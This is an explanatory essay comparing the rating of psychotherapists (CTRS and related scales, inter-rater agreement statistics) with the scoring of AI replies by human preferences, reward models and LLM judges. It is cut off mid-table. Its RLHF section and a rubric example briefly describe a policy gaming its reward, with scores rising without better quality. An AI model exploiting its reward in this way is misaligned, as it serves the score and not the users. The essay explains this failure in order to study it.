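# Supervising AI behaviour without ground truth: what the rating of psychotherapists teaches

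## Judging work that has no answer key

Developers train AI models partly by scoring their outputs. Software can score a sum by comparing it with an answer key, or a computer program by running it to see whether it works. These checks rely on ground truth, meaning a correct answer or a measured result against which anyone can test a judgement. Many of the tasks people give language models, such as comforting a frightened person or writing a short story, cannot be checked this way. These tasks are called non-verifiable, and someone has to judge the quality of the output instead.

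Psychotherapy researchers have faced the same difficulty for over forty years. Trained raters listen to recorded sessions and score how well the therapist worked, on the assumption that patients gain more from good sessions. Researchers also measure how the patients fare, so they can compare the ratings with results, which developers of language models often cannot do. People in both fields need to know what they can infer from a high rating.

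### A course of therapy and its supervisor

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem such as depression going. Malkomsen, Wilberg and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*, describe a fairly typical course. They randomly assigned 100 depressed outpatients in Oslo to CBT or to psychodynamic therapy, which looks for links between present troubles, past experience and unconscious feelings. The CBT therapists offered 16 weekly sessions and then three monthly booster sessions. In the first three sessions, patient and therapist listed goals and worked out how the patient's past, beliefs and reactions were connected. A session usually opened with the patient scoring their mood from 0 to 100. The two then reviewed last week's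 homework and agreed an agenda, and the therapist closed with a summary and new homework. In between, the therapist used techniques such as Socratic questioning, which uses open questions to lead patients to examine their own beliefs, and behavioural activation, which means planning rewarding activities to break a cycle of avoidance.

The outcome of a therapy is the change in the patient's symptoms or functioning, usually measured by questionnaire before and after treatment. In the Oslo trial, interviewers who did not know which therapy a patient had received scored depression on the Hamilton scale, where 7 or less counts as normal. The CBT patients' average fell from 18.3 to 9.9 over 28 weeks. Of all the patients who returned for the final interview, 79% had improved, and 6% had worsened, by more than measurement error could explain. Only 32% had reached the normal range.

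Therapists in training have a clinical supervisor, and many keep one afterwards. The supervisor is a senior colleague who hears about the therapist's current cases and gives feedback. Wade and Waller (2025), in *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes of cognitive behaviour therapy*, recommend that supervisors also use role play and comment on recorded sessions. *Learning Processes and Acquisition of Knowledge and Skills in Training and Supervision* adopts a definition of supervision that also includes monitoring the quality of care and acting as gatekeeper to the profession.

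It is uncertain whether any of this helps patients. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, pooled nine comparisons and found that patients' symptoms were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower when their therapists had received the supervision under study. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the nine compared one form of supervision with another, which could have hidden a benefit, but the other six gave nearly the same figure. In AI, "supervision" has a broader meaning and covers any signal that steers a model in training towards some outputs and away from others.

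### Why researchers record and rate sessions

A therapy can fail in a trial because it does not work or because the therapists did not deliver it. In *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol*, Waltz, Addis and colleagues therefore asked researchers to check that therapists had followed the treatment manual and done so competently. Drug trials need less checking. In *Comments on “Evidence-Based Behavioral Medicine”*, Nezu and Nezu point out that pills are identical, so counting them measures the dose, whereas two therapists with the same manual may differ widely in skill.

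Adherence is how far a therapist used the techniques that the treatment prescribes, and competence is how skilfully and appropriately the therapist used them. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, compare adherence to a surgeon's choice of the right procedure and competence to the surgeon's skill in performing it. If the manual tells the therapist to explain why the treatment should help, a therapist who rushes through the explanation while the patient is still upset about a quarrel at home has adhered, but not competently. A competent therapist would explain it in plain words and relate it to the quarrel. The two ratings still overlap, because raters can't judge how well a therapist used a technique unless the therapist used it.

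Integrity, also called fidelity, requires adherence, competence and a clear difference between the treatment and others. The Oslo trial tested for that difference by having two raters score 40 randomly chosen sessions without knowing which therapy they were watching. On the cognitive-behavioural subscale, the CBT therapists averaged 3.33 and the psychodynamic therapists 0.61. The two groups were clearly doing different things, but the comparison does not show how well they did them.

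Raters and patients can also score the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. It consists of their bond and their agreement on goals and tasks. Wade and Waller stress that the bond alone is not enough, because the two may like each other and still avoid the work of therapy.

Training courses and health services also use ratings to judge individual therapists. Fairburn and Cooper explain that judging therapists by their patients' recovery is misleading, because patients differ in how ill they are and in what else is going wrong in their lives. Research on cardiac surgeons traced most of the variation in their patients' death rates to the share of high-risk patients each surgeon took on.

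Small caseloads make it even harder to judge therapists by their results. The 18 therapists in Oslo treated an average of 5.6 patients each. If 18 equally good therapists each treated six patients, and every patient had a 32% chance of reaching the normal range, each therapist would have about a 10% chance that no patient got there and about a 9% chance that four or more did. Luck alone would make one or two therapists look like failures and one or two look outstanding.

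A recording lets raters observe the therapist's conduct directly. According to Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, best practice is for more than one rater to score a random sample of recordings from all phases of the treatment, using a tested scale with a detailed manual. *Intolerance-of-uncertainty therapy versus metacognitive therapy for generalized anxiety disorder* recorded every session so that no therapist could know which ones the raters would hear. Fairburn and Cooper found, however, that in everyday practice therapists often choose which sessions are rated, and the rater often knows the therapist.

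### Reliability, validity and correlation

Reliability is how far ratings of the same thing agree, across raters or occasions. In Oslo, both raters scored ten of the sessions. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated, was 0.94 and 0.95 on the two subscales. However, telling CBT from psychodynamic therapy is easy. It is harder to get raters to agree on how *well* a therapist conducts CBT, and Fairburn and Cooper judged that agreement less than satisfactory.

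Validity is how far a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Two raters with stopwatches could agree to the second on how long a therapist talked, but that figure would not measure skill. The usual instrument for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which has 11 items, each scored 0 to 6. Fairburn and Cooper wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet established that such scales are valid or that their pass marks are set at the right level.

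One way to test whether the ratings are valid is to check whether patients of higher-rated therapists recover better. The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. It is 1 when they rise together exactly along the line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Power and colleagues report r = 0.17 between competence and outcome in one group of studies. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which here is about 3%. If both measures follow a bell curve, a patient whose therapist scored above the median has about a 55% chance of an above-median outcome, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. Even this correlation doesn't show that competence causes recovery, because a patient who is easy to treat can make a therapist look skilful and then recover anyway.

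### How human judgement trains a language model

Engineers call the AI model in training a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions, which for a language model means turning a user's prompt into a reply. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next they collect people's preferences between alternative replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, the policy writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely.

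The recipe relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model's scores can therefore rank replies to a prompt, but they can't show whether even the best reply is good enough.

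Annotators' choices are noisy, vary from person to person and carry little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check, since the office-holder can change. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it, which might have been accuracy, caution or length. Because the reward model is trained on such ambiguous labels, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Without it, the policy may drift into overoptimisation, which means its score keeps rising without a matching improvement in quality.

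Training on checkable answers needs no model of human preference. *RubricHub* (2026) describes the method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on whether code passes its tests or a mathematical solution is correct. It has worked very well in coding and mathematics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) names creative writing and brainstorming as tasks where the method stalls because there is no verifier, and where researchers have turned to LLM judges.

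An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to rate outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each quality, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no answers. The CTRS is an analytic rubric under this classification, with the human rater in the role of the judge and the therapist in the role of the policy.

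The parallel is limited because a training algorithm uses only the score and the penalty for straying from the starting policy, so it moves the policy towards whatever raises the score. A trainee therapist hears about only a handful of ratings and has other reasons to want the patient well.

### Three kinds of missing ground truth

Researchers use "non-verifiable" in more than one sense. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses it for tasks with no single correct answer, while *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* attributes the difficulty to the lack of a verifier. A question can have a correct answer that no one can verify, and the value of a high rating depends on which problem is present.

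Sometimes there is no correct answer. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A brisk reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. People can disagree about which is better without anyone being wrong. A high rating means that the raters liked the reply, so it makes sense to ask who they were and whether the eventual users resemble them.

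Therapy does produce a result, but it comes late and is noisy. A rater who scores the third session is in effect forecasting an outcome that will be measured months later, if at all. Of the 100 Oslo patients, 19 never came to the final assessment. Even a completed questionnaire doesn't show how that patient would have done without treatment. Across many patients, though, much of the noise averages out, and researchers can check whether highly rated sessions precede recovery more often than poorly rated ones, which gives the ratings a predictive record that anyone can inspect.

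Sometimes a correct answer exists but the judge cannot recognise it. An annotator who did not know who governed South Africa could only have compared the tone of the two answers. LLM judges run the same risk because, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* points out, they often evaluate a response only by reading it. Adding more judges of the same kind does not help, because they share the gap in knowledge and their resulting agreement looks like reliability. Better-informed judges may help, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests using specialised judges where a general one lacks knowledge of the field. Until someone competent has checked the answer, a high rating shows only that the judge found no fault in it.

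A single conversation can contain all of these. When an AI system counsels a depressed user, its tone is a matter of taste. Its statement about a drug's side effects is true or false, whether or not the rater knows which. Whether the user recovers will only be known later. One overall score combines the three, so a reply could score highly because it was pleasant to read, even if it was wrong about the drug and didn't help the user recover.

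## Writing the rating scale

Before anyone can rate a session, someone has to write down what a good one contains. Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive therapy, and his colleague Jeffrey Young did this in 1980 with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). Researchers have since produced more than 60 measures of how faithfully therapists deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, according to *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020).

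### The eleven items of the CTRS

Raters fill in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), which has eleven items. Six cover general therapeutic skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness (warmth, confidence and professionalism), collaboration, and pacing. The other five cover the cognitive therapy itself: guided discovery, focusing on key thoughts or behaviours, the strategy for change, applying techniques, and homework. For each item, the form describes what a therapist does at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a rater who places the therapist between two descriptions gives the odd number between them.

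Guided discovery, for example, means using questions to help patients reach their own conclusions. A therapist who lectures or cross-examines the patient scores 0. One who relies too heavily on persuasion, but is supportive enough that the patient does not feel attacked, scores 2. One who mostly helps the patient examine evidence and weigh alternatives scores 4, and one who is especially adept at this scores 6. Young and Beck (1980), in the *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, liken the good therapist to a skilled teacher rather than a lawyer. Raters must still use a lot of judgment to decide what counts as "especially adept" or "too heavily".

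The instructions narrow that freedom somewhat. Raters should allow for how difficult the patient seems. They judge strategy by the plan alone, however well the therapist carried it out, and technique by the execution alone, even if the technique didn't suit the problem. On both items, they must ignore whether the patient changed. Otherwise, researchers who later compared ratings with recovery would partly be comparing recovery with itself.

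Young and Beck considered the halo effect the most serious problem they had seen in raters. Someone who thinks a therapist is good tends to mark every item high. They advise raters to note good and bad points while listening, and to follow the printed descriptions even when the total doesn't match their gut feeling.

The 11 scores add up to a maximum of 66, and researchers often treat 40 as the pass mark for competence. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes 40 as the convention in clinical trials of CBT, while *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial of training for Australian social workers, used 39. The form labels a score of 3 "satisfactory", so a therapist who is satisfactory on every item gets 33 and fails. In Goldberg and colleagues' sample of community therapists, the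 average total was 19.9 before training and 38.8 at the six-month follow-up. The pass mark is therefore close to the average score of trained therapists, so a point or two can decide who counts as competent.

### What the British revision changed

A group in Newcastle upon Tyne published the CTS-R in 2001. *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) lists 12 items. The two new ones concern drawing out the patient's emotions and behaviour. Understanding and strategy for change no longer have their own items. The manual also has rules against counting the same skill twice. For instance, setting an agenda takes collaboration, but raters credit that collaboration only under the agenda item.

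The revision tied the scores to the Dreyfus model of how people acquire skills, which the Newcastle group extended to six levels, from incompetent to expert. A novice follows taught rules and can't adjust to circumstances, while an expert no longer needs the rules and works from a deep, unspoken grasp of the problem. Raters give the top marks only to therapists who show great skill, particularly with difficult patients, such as those who are very aggressive or avoidant.

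*Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001) defines 0 on its rating form as not adhering to an aspect of therapy and 6 as adhering with very high skill. One number thus covers both adherence and competence. The manual also gives a 0 for "highly inappropriate performance", so a therapist who never set homework and one who set harmful homework could receive the same score.

The Newcastle centre set its pass mark at 36 out of 72, an average of 3 per item. The manual describes a 3 as competent, with some problems or inconsistencies. The pass mark is 50% of the maximum, against 61% for the CTRS. These percentages do not show which test is harder, because the items and descriptions differ.

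### Rating techniques instead of skill

Researchers who want to know which treatment a therapist delivered can learn little from a broad judgement of skill. They faced this question in a large American depression trial of the 1980s, which compared CBT with interpersonal psychotherapy, a treatment that works on the patient's relationships and losses. Steven Hollon and colleagues wrote the Collaborative Study Psychotherapy Rating Scale for that trial. Each item describes a specific thing a therapist might do, and raters mark on a seven-point scale how extensively the therapist did it. A CBT therapist should score high on the CBT items and low on the interpersonal ones, so the rival therapy's items serve as a list of forbidden techniques.

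Ratings on this scale distinguished the trial's treatments, but that result depends on which items the researchers chose. When other researchers compared sessions from the same trial with an ideal prototype of each therapy, even the interpersonal therapy sessions resembled the CBT prototype most closely.

The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis (CTS-Psy) divides therapy more finely. Haddock and colleagues published it in 2001 for work with patients who may hear voices or hold delusional beliefs. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 60 items, six in each of ten categories. In the homework category, for example, raters check whether the therapist reviewed last week's task, explained the reason for the new one, and asked whether the patient expected any problems with it.

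Raters code each item 1 if the therapist appropriately included the technique, 0 if the therapist inappropriately left it out, and 9 if the therapist appropriately left it out. Pillai and colleagues then converted every 9 to a 1, so an appropriate omission earned full credit. No code covers a technique that the therapist used but should have left out.

Yes-or-no items also cannot separate good from excellent. *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, the protocol for a psychosis trial, added a five-point scale to the CTS-Psy in case too many therapists reached the top score. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* likewise used graded ratings in its new adherence scale.

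### Two therapists and one patient

An invented example shows how the choice of scale can change who scores higher. Dana, who is depressed, arrives upset. She agreed to keep an activity diary but has not done so. Her closest friend has not answered her messages since Monday, and Dana has concluded that the friend is tired of her.

Therapist A asks Dana to score her mood, asks about the diary, and writes an agenda with two topics, the friend and Dana's poor sleep. A asks what the silence means to her. Dana says it means she wears people out. A asks what else could explain it, and Dana starts to cry as she says that the friend's mother went into hospital on Monday. A says, "There you are, she's just busy," and tells Dana to stop assuming the worst. For homework, A hands her a standard form for recording upsetting thoughts, explains its purpose, and asks whether anything might stop her filling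 it in.

Therapist B skips the mood score, the diary and the agenda, and says it sounds like a painful week. B also asks what the silence means and gets the same answer. When Dana mentions the hospital, B pauses, then asks what she would be doing if it were her own mother. "Sitting by the bed with my phone off," says Dana, and then, "Maybe it isn't about me." They agree that she will note down the reply she expects and then write to ask after the mother. B explains that this will let her check her prediction.

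The table scores both therapists on three CTRS items and then on eight yes-or-no items adapted from the CTS-Psy and a Beck Institute checklist.

| | Therapist A | Therapist B |
|---|---|---|
| **CTRS items (0 to 6)** | | |
| Understanding | 2 | 5 |
| Guided discovery | 2 | 5 |
| Homework | 4 | 3 |
| *Total out of 18* | *8* | *13* |
| **Technique checklist** | | |
| Checked mood | Yes | No |
| Set an agenda | Yes | No |
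| Reviewed homework | Yes | No |
| Asked what the event meant | Yes | Yes |
| Asked a question that opened up another explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Assigned homework | Yes | Yes |
| Explained the reason for it | Yes | Yes |
| Asked about obstacles | Yes | No |
| *Total out of 8* | *8* | *4* |

A's work fits the CTRS descriptions for a 2, because A heard Dana's words but missed her distress, and supplied the conclusion instead of letting her reach it. On homework, B loses marks for ignoring the diary but gains some for designing a task around Dana's own fear. B is well ahead on the CTRS items. On the checklist, A has a perfect score and B has half as many points, because A used every technique listed and the checklist has no place to record how A used them.

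Many specialists would side with the CTRS here. For *Expert Insight into the Assessment of Competence in Cognitive behavioural Therapy*, Muse and McManus (2016) interviewed 19 British experts, who worried about assessments that reward "CBT technicians", meaning therapists who apply techniques mechanically. The experts also observed that the existing scales had come to define competence.

Still, the checklist has the advantage that two observers would probably agree B never set an agenda, whereas they might argue over whether B's guided discovery deserved a 4 or a 6.

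### Omissions, totals and excerpts

The CTS-Psy's code for appropriate omission would narrow the gap between the two therapists. If a rater decides that B was right to skip the mood score, the agenda and the diary because Dana was so upset, B's total rises from 4 to 7, one short of A's. But to award those points, the rater has to judge what Dana needed at that moment, and a checklist is supposed to make that kind of clinical judgement unnecessary. The CTRS is less explicit about omissions. Raters may set aside a description that does not fit the session, but they must still give every item a number.

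More detailed items don't remove the difficulty either. In *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019) had six experienced raters explain their scores on the CTS-R and on a newer scale whose items included examples of specific behaviour. When a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some raters averaged the two, while others went by the best or worst moment. When a therapist set up a technique properly but applied it to a side issue, some raters gave a low mark for the poor choice of topic, and others gave a high mark for the execution.

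Some researchers therefore prefer a few general items. Roth and colleagues point out that raters may then give the same overall score for different reasons, and nobody can tell. They suggest asking for general judgements based on detailed descriptions of behaviour. *Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* lists a scale that separates presence from skill, the Cognitive Therapy Adherence-Competence Scale. Raters score each of its 21 items once for adherence and once for competence, so A's questions could earn a high mark for presence and a low one for skill.

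The Beck Institute's newer form combines a checklist with a judgement of skill in a single score. Miller's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised Scoring Rubric* (2022) keeps the 11 CTRS items but scores each from 0 to 3. On most items, a therapist earns a 2 by meeting every listed requirement. The agenda item has five, including a mood check and a review of the previous homework. To earn a 3, the therapist must also have covered the client's important concerns and either followed the agenda or openly discussed departing from it. The pass mark is 22 out of 33. B would get 0 or 1 on the agenda item however well the conversation went.

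Adding up the items lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. A therapist who scores 4 on ten of the eleven CTRS items reaches the pass mark of 40 even with a 0 on interpersonal effectiveness, the score for a therapist who seems hostile or demeaning. A minimum on each item prevents this. The trial reported in *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* required at least half the total marks on the CTS-R and no item below 2. But with a minimum, a single harsh or mistaken score can fail a good therapist.

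Raters also need to know how much of the session to hear. In *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022) cut the CTS-R to four items and had experienced therapists use them to rate 50 fifteen-minute samples. The scores corresponded well with experts' earlier CTS-R ratings of the same sessions. Short samples could make rating much cheaper, but they suit some items better than others. Therapists usually set the agenda in the first few minutes and homework near the end, so a sample from the middle would miss both.

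### Whether the items measure separate skills

Eleven scores are more useful than one only if they carry different information. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. If therapists who score high on one item also score high on all the others, the eleven items may be measuring the same quality.

Goldberg and colleagues analysed 1,264 ratings of 413 therapists training in CBT at 26 American agencies. They separated two kinds of variation: how one therapist's sessions differ from each other, and how therapists differ on average. Across the sessions of a single therapist, the items formed three groups:

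- **Structure:** agenda, feedback, pacing and homework.
- **CBT skills:** guided discovery, key thoughts and behaviours, strategy, and technique.
- **Relationship:** understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration.

These groups don't match the two parts of the form, since homework was grouped with the agenda and not with the CBT techniques. When the researchers compared therapists' averages, a single factor was enough to explain the differences. A supervisor can reasonably tell a therapist that one session had good structure but little warmth. The data give much less support for describing one therapist as generally strong on structure and another as strong on warmth.

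Only 12% of the variation in total scores was between therapists. The rest was between sessions of the same therapist and included differences between patients and rating errors. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that competence may be a property of sessions more than of therapists. If so, certifying a therapist on one recording is risky.

The halo effect could produce some of these groupings, because one rater scored all 11 items for each session. The groupings may also be unstable, because researchers who analysed sessions with adults and with children separately found a different structure for each, and neither matched the earlier results.

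Factor analysis also cannot reveal a skill that the scale leaves out. Exposure, in which patients face what they fear, is now a standard part of many CBT treatments, but Goldberg and colleagues note that the word "exposure" does not appear in the 1980 manual. The scale therefore has no item specifically for rating how well a therapist does it.

### The same choices in rubrics for AI

Pillai and colleagues had to make many of these choices again when they gave the CTS-Psy to language models as judges. They excluded the scale's overall score because it was a holistic judgement that nobody could check as a separate fact. They kept an item on whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, although the models saw only transcripts and so had to rate tone without evidence.

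Another choice was whether to present all 60 items at once or one category at a time. When the models had to cite evidence before scoring, presenting one category at a time raised Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.72 (guessing scores 0.5). Gemma4-26B, a larger model, did slightly better with all 60 items together, so splitting up a rubric does not always help.

Rating a single chatbot reply is like rating an excerpt from therapy. A judge who sees only that reply cannot tell whether the chatbot later asked how its advice had worked out. Total scores carry the same risk as in therapy, because a pleasant but dangerous answer could still score high enough to pass. Requiring a minimum score for safety would prevent this.

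The easiest choice to overlook may be leaving out something that isn't needed. Suppose a rubric gives one point for acknowledging the user's feelings, another for asking a question and another for suggesting professional help. A user who wants to know when a pharmacy closes needs none of these, but a reply that gives only the closing time scores 0 out of 3. Developers who use that score as a reward will train the model to behave like Therapist A.

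## Training raters and measuring their agreement

Even with a carefully written scale, raters have to use their judgement, for example to decide whether a therapist's questions deserve a 4 or a 6. Research teams train raters to make these decisions in the same way, then measure how closely their ratings agree to see how well the training worked.

### How raters learn a scale

Training usually starts with the manual and a practice recording. Each rater scores the recording alone, and then the group compares scores and discusses the differences until everyone interprets the manual's descriptions the same way. Researchers call this calibration. Raters often meet again during a study because they drift, slowly becoming stricter or more lenient.

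Paunov, Weck and colleagues (2024), in *Competence Ratings in Psychotherapy Training*, compared raters with different backgrounds. Three pairs each scored the same 359 videos over a year. The videos showed psychology students practising set therapy tasks with people trained to act depressed. One pair were licensed CBT therapists with 8 and 14 years of practice, who attended a ten-hour workshop. The other four were final-year psychology students, two with five hours of training and two with two and a half. All the raters also had six one-hour meetings, but the students with the least training met without a supervisor.

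Clinical experience gave no consistent advantage in agreement on these short role plays, but the students with more training and supervision agreed better than the other students on most scales. On a German version of the cognitive therapy scale, the ICC was 0.78 for the supervised students, 0.72 for the therapists and 0.66 for the unsupervised students. On empathy, it was 0.67 for both the therapists and the supervised students, and 0.39 for the unsupervised students. On basic communication skills, it was 0.77 for the therapists, 0.66 for the supervised students and 0.72 for the unsupervised students. The unsupervised students also gave higher marks for competence than the other two groups, and their agreement declined over the year. Each condition had only one pair of raters, so differences between the individuals could also explain these results.

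A short course may raise confidence without improving agreement. Loades and Armstrong (2016), in *The challenge of training supervisors to use direct assessments of clinical competence*, ran a workshop on the CTS-R for 34 clinical supervisors. Afterwards the supervisors felt more familiar with the scale and more confident using it, but their ratings agreed as poorly as before.

### What the statistics count as disagreement

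The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which raters give the same answer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which reviews how AI researchers report agreement, gives the example of the contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They agreed 72–77% of the time, but two people who chose between two replies by tossing coins would still agree half the time.

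Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If they agree on a share p of cases, and would agree on a share c by chance alone, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, if they agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.50.

Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 replies "safe" and give the same label to 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. If each had labelled 50 replies safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. When every rating falls in one category, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened in *MedCaseAgent* (2026), where clinicians and a language model checked AI-written medical case reports for invented content and all gave the same verdict.

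In its basic form, kappa counts ratings of 5 and 6 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 6. A weighted version penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some scores are missing. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average disagreement between raters on the same case and E is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from all raters' scores on all cases. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when scores for the same case differ more than randomly drawn scores would.

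The ICC splits the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between sessions (S), differences in how strict the raters are (R), and everything else (E). The version for absolute agreement is S/(S + R + E). The version for consistency leaves out R, so differences in strictness don't lower it.

These choices can matter a lot. Suppose one rater gives five sessions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a CTRS item, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The raters put the sessions in the same order but never give the same score.

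| Statistic | What lowers it | Value for these ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | Scores that depart from a straight line | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | Differences in how raters order and space the sessions | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | The same, plus differences in strictness | 0.56 |
| Kappa, weighted | Gaps between scores, squared | 0.50 |
| Alpha | Squared gaps, compared with everyone's scores pooled together | 0.40 |
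| Kappa, basic | Any mismatch, however small | −0.14 |

Consistency between raters is enough for a researcher who only wants to rank therapists, but an examiner with a pass mark needs absolute agreement, because a candidate who passes with a lenient rater may fail with a strict one.

Agreement statistics also depend on how much the cases differ. If raters' errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the sessions has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same raters score more similar sessions, whose quality has a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.20 even though the raters are no less accurate.

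### Why published figures differ so much

Vallis, Shaw and Dobson tested the CTRS on ten tapes in 1986 and found an ICC of 0.59. Researchers later pooled 20 studies of competence ratings, covering 1,272 tapes, and obtained an ICC of 0.82. The individual studies ranged from 0.42 to 0.97, and the researchers attributed about 90% of that spread to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They could not establish which differences mattered, because neither rater training nor anything else they tested had a statistically significant effect, although 20 studies are few for such a test.

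Some of the spread comes from how researchers report their results. An ICC can describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, and averages are more reliable. In Alfonsson and colleagues' test of the four-item CTS-R, the same ratings gave 0.76 for a single rater and 0.90 for the average. Paunov and colleagues' figures are for the average of two raters. Their 0.72 becomes 0.56 for a single therapist rater, close to what Vallis found.

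Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Roth and colleagues describe a depression trial, published in 2006, in which two raters from the research team and an outside expert scored recordings. The two insiders had an ICC of 0.94. With the outsider included, it fell to 0.47, although all three were experts in CBT. In another comparison, two outside experts and an insider barely agreed, with ICCs of 0.01 to 0.08. Raters who work together can come to interpret the scale in a way that other experts do not. Their high agreement shows that they apply this interpretation consistently, but the interpretation may still be wrong.

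Roth and colleagues tested how the CTS-R performs in ordinary use by having six tutors on a CBT course independently score 25 recordings of trainees. The tutors had used the scale for years and held annual meetings to keep their marking consistent, but the ICC for a single rater was 0.42. Leaving out the tutor who agreed least with the others raised it to 0.52. Roth and colleagues concluded that the scale is still useful for giving trainees feedback, but that a course should not pass or fail anyone on such a score without further checks.

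*Evaluating Psychotherapist Competence* (Kring, Cozart and colleagues, 2022) measured where disagreements of this kind come from. Eleven licensed psychologists, with no training as raters, scored 129 five-minute clips of eight trainees working with 22 clients. Differences in leniency accounted for 24% of the variation in scores. Another 7% arose because raters were harsher on some trainees than on others. Differences in leniency don't affect the ranking if every rater scores every trainee, because each rater's leniency shifts all the trainees' marks equally. But if each trainee has a different examiner, those with lenient examiners have an advantage.

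From these results, Kring and colleagues estimated how reliable other arrangements would be, using a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 like the ICC. It passed 0.50 only when four raters watched each trainee with three clients, for 15 minutes per client. They found this somewhat encouraging because it meant that experts share an idea of competence even without training, but few courses can spare four examiners for each trainee.

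Raters also agree more on some qualities than on others. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026), eight reviewers with backgrounds in psychology or AI rated how strongly language models' replies used three CBT techniques. Alpha reached 0.43 for Socratic questioning with one model's replies, but never exceeded 0.20 for validation, which means acknowledging the user's feelings. Student coders in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) likewise agreed least on emotional reactions and reflection. But raters can agree about warmth. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a kappa of 0.80 for how soothing a reply was, compared with 0.40 for endorsement.

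Sinha and colleagues also asked their reviewers whether they would keep each reply, swap it for an alternative or reject all the options. These choices are much like the preferences used to train reward models, and the reviewers' agreement on them was close to chance (kappa between 0.02 and 0.12).

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly qualified raters would give a clearer signal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from inattention to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user with a drinking problem only hints that evenings have become "more... elaborate", while another admits to drinking far more than before. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama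 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies.

Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing where their scores differed. The table shows how well they agreed and the average score each gave.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | A's mean | B's mean | C's mean |
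|---|---|---|---|---|---|
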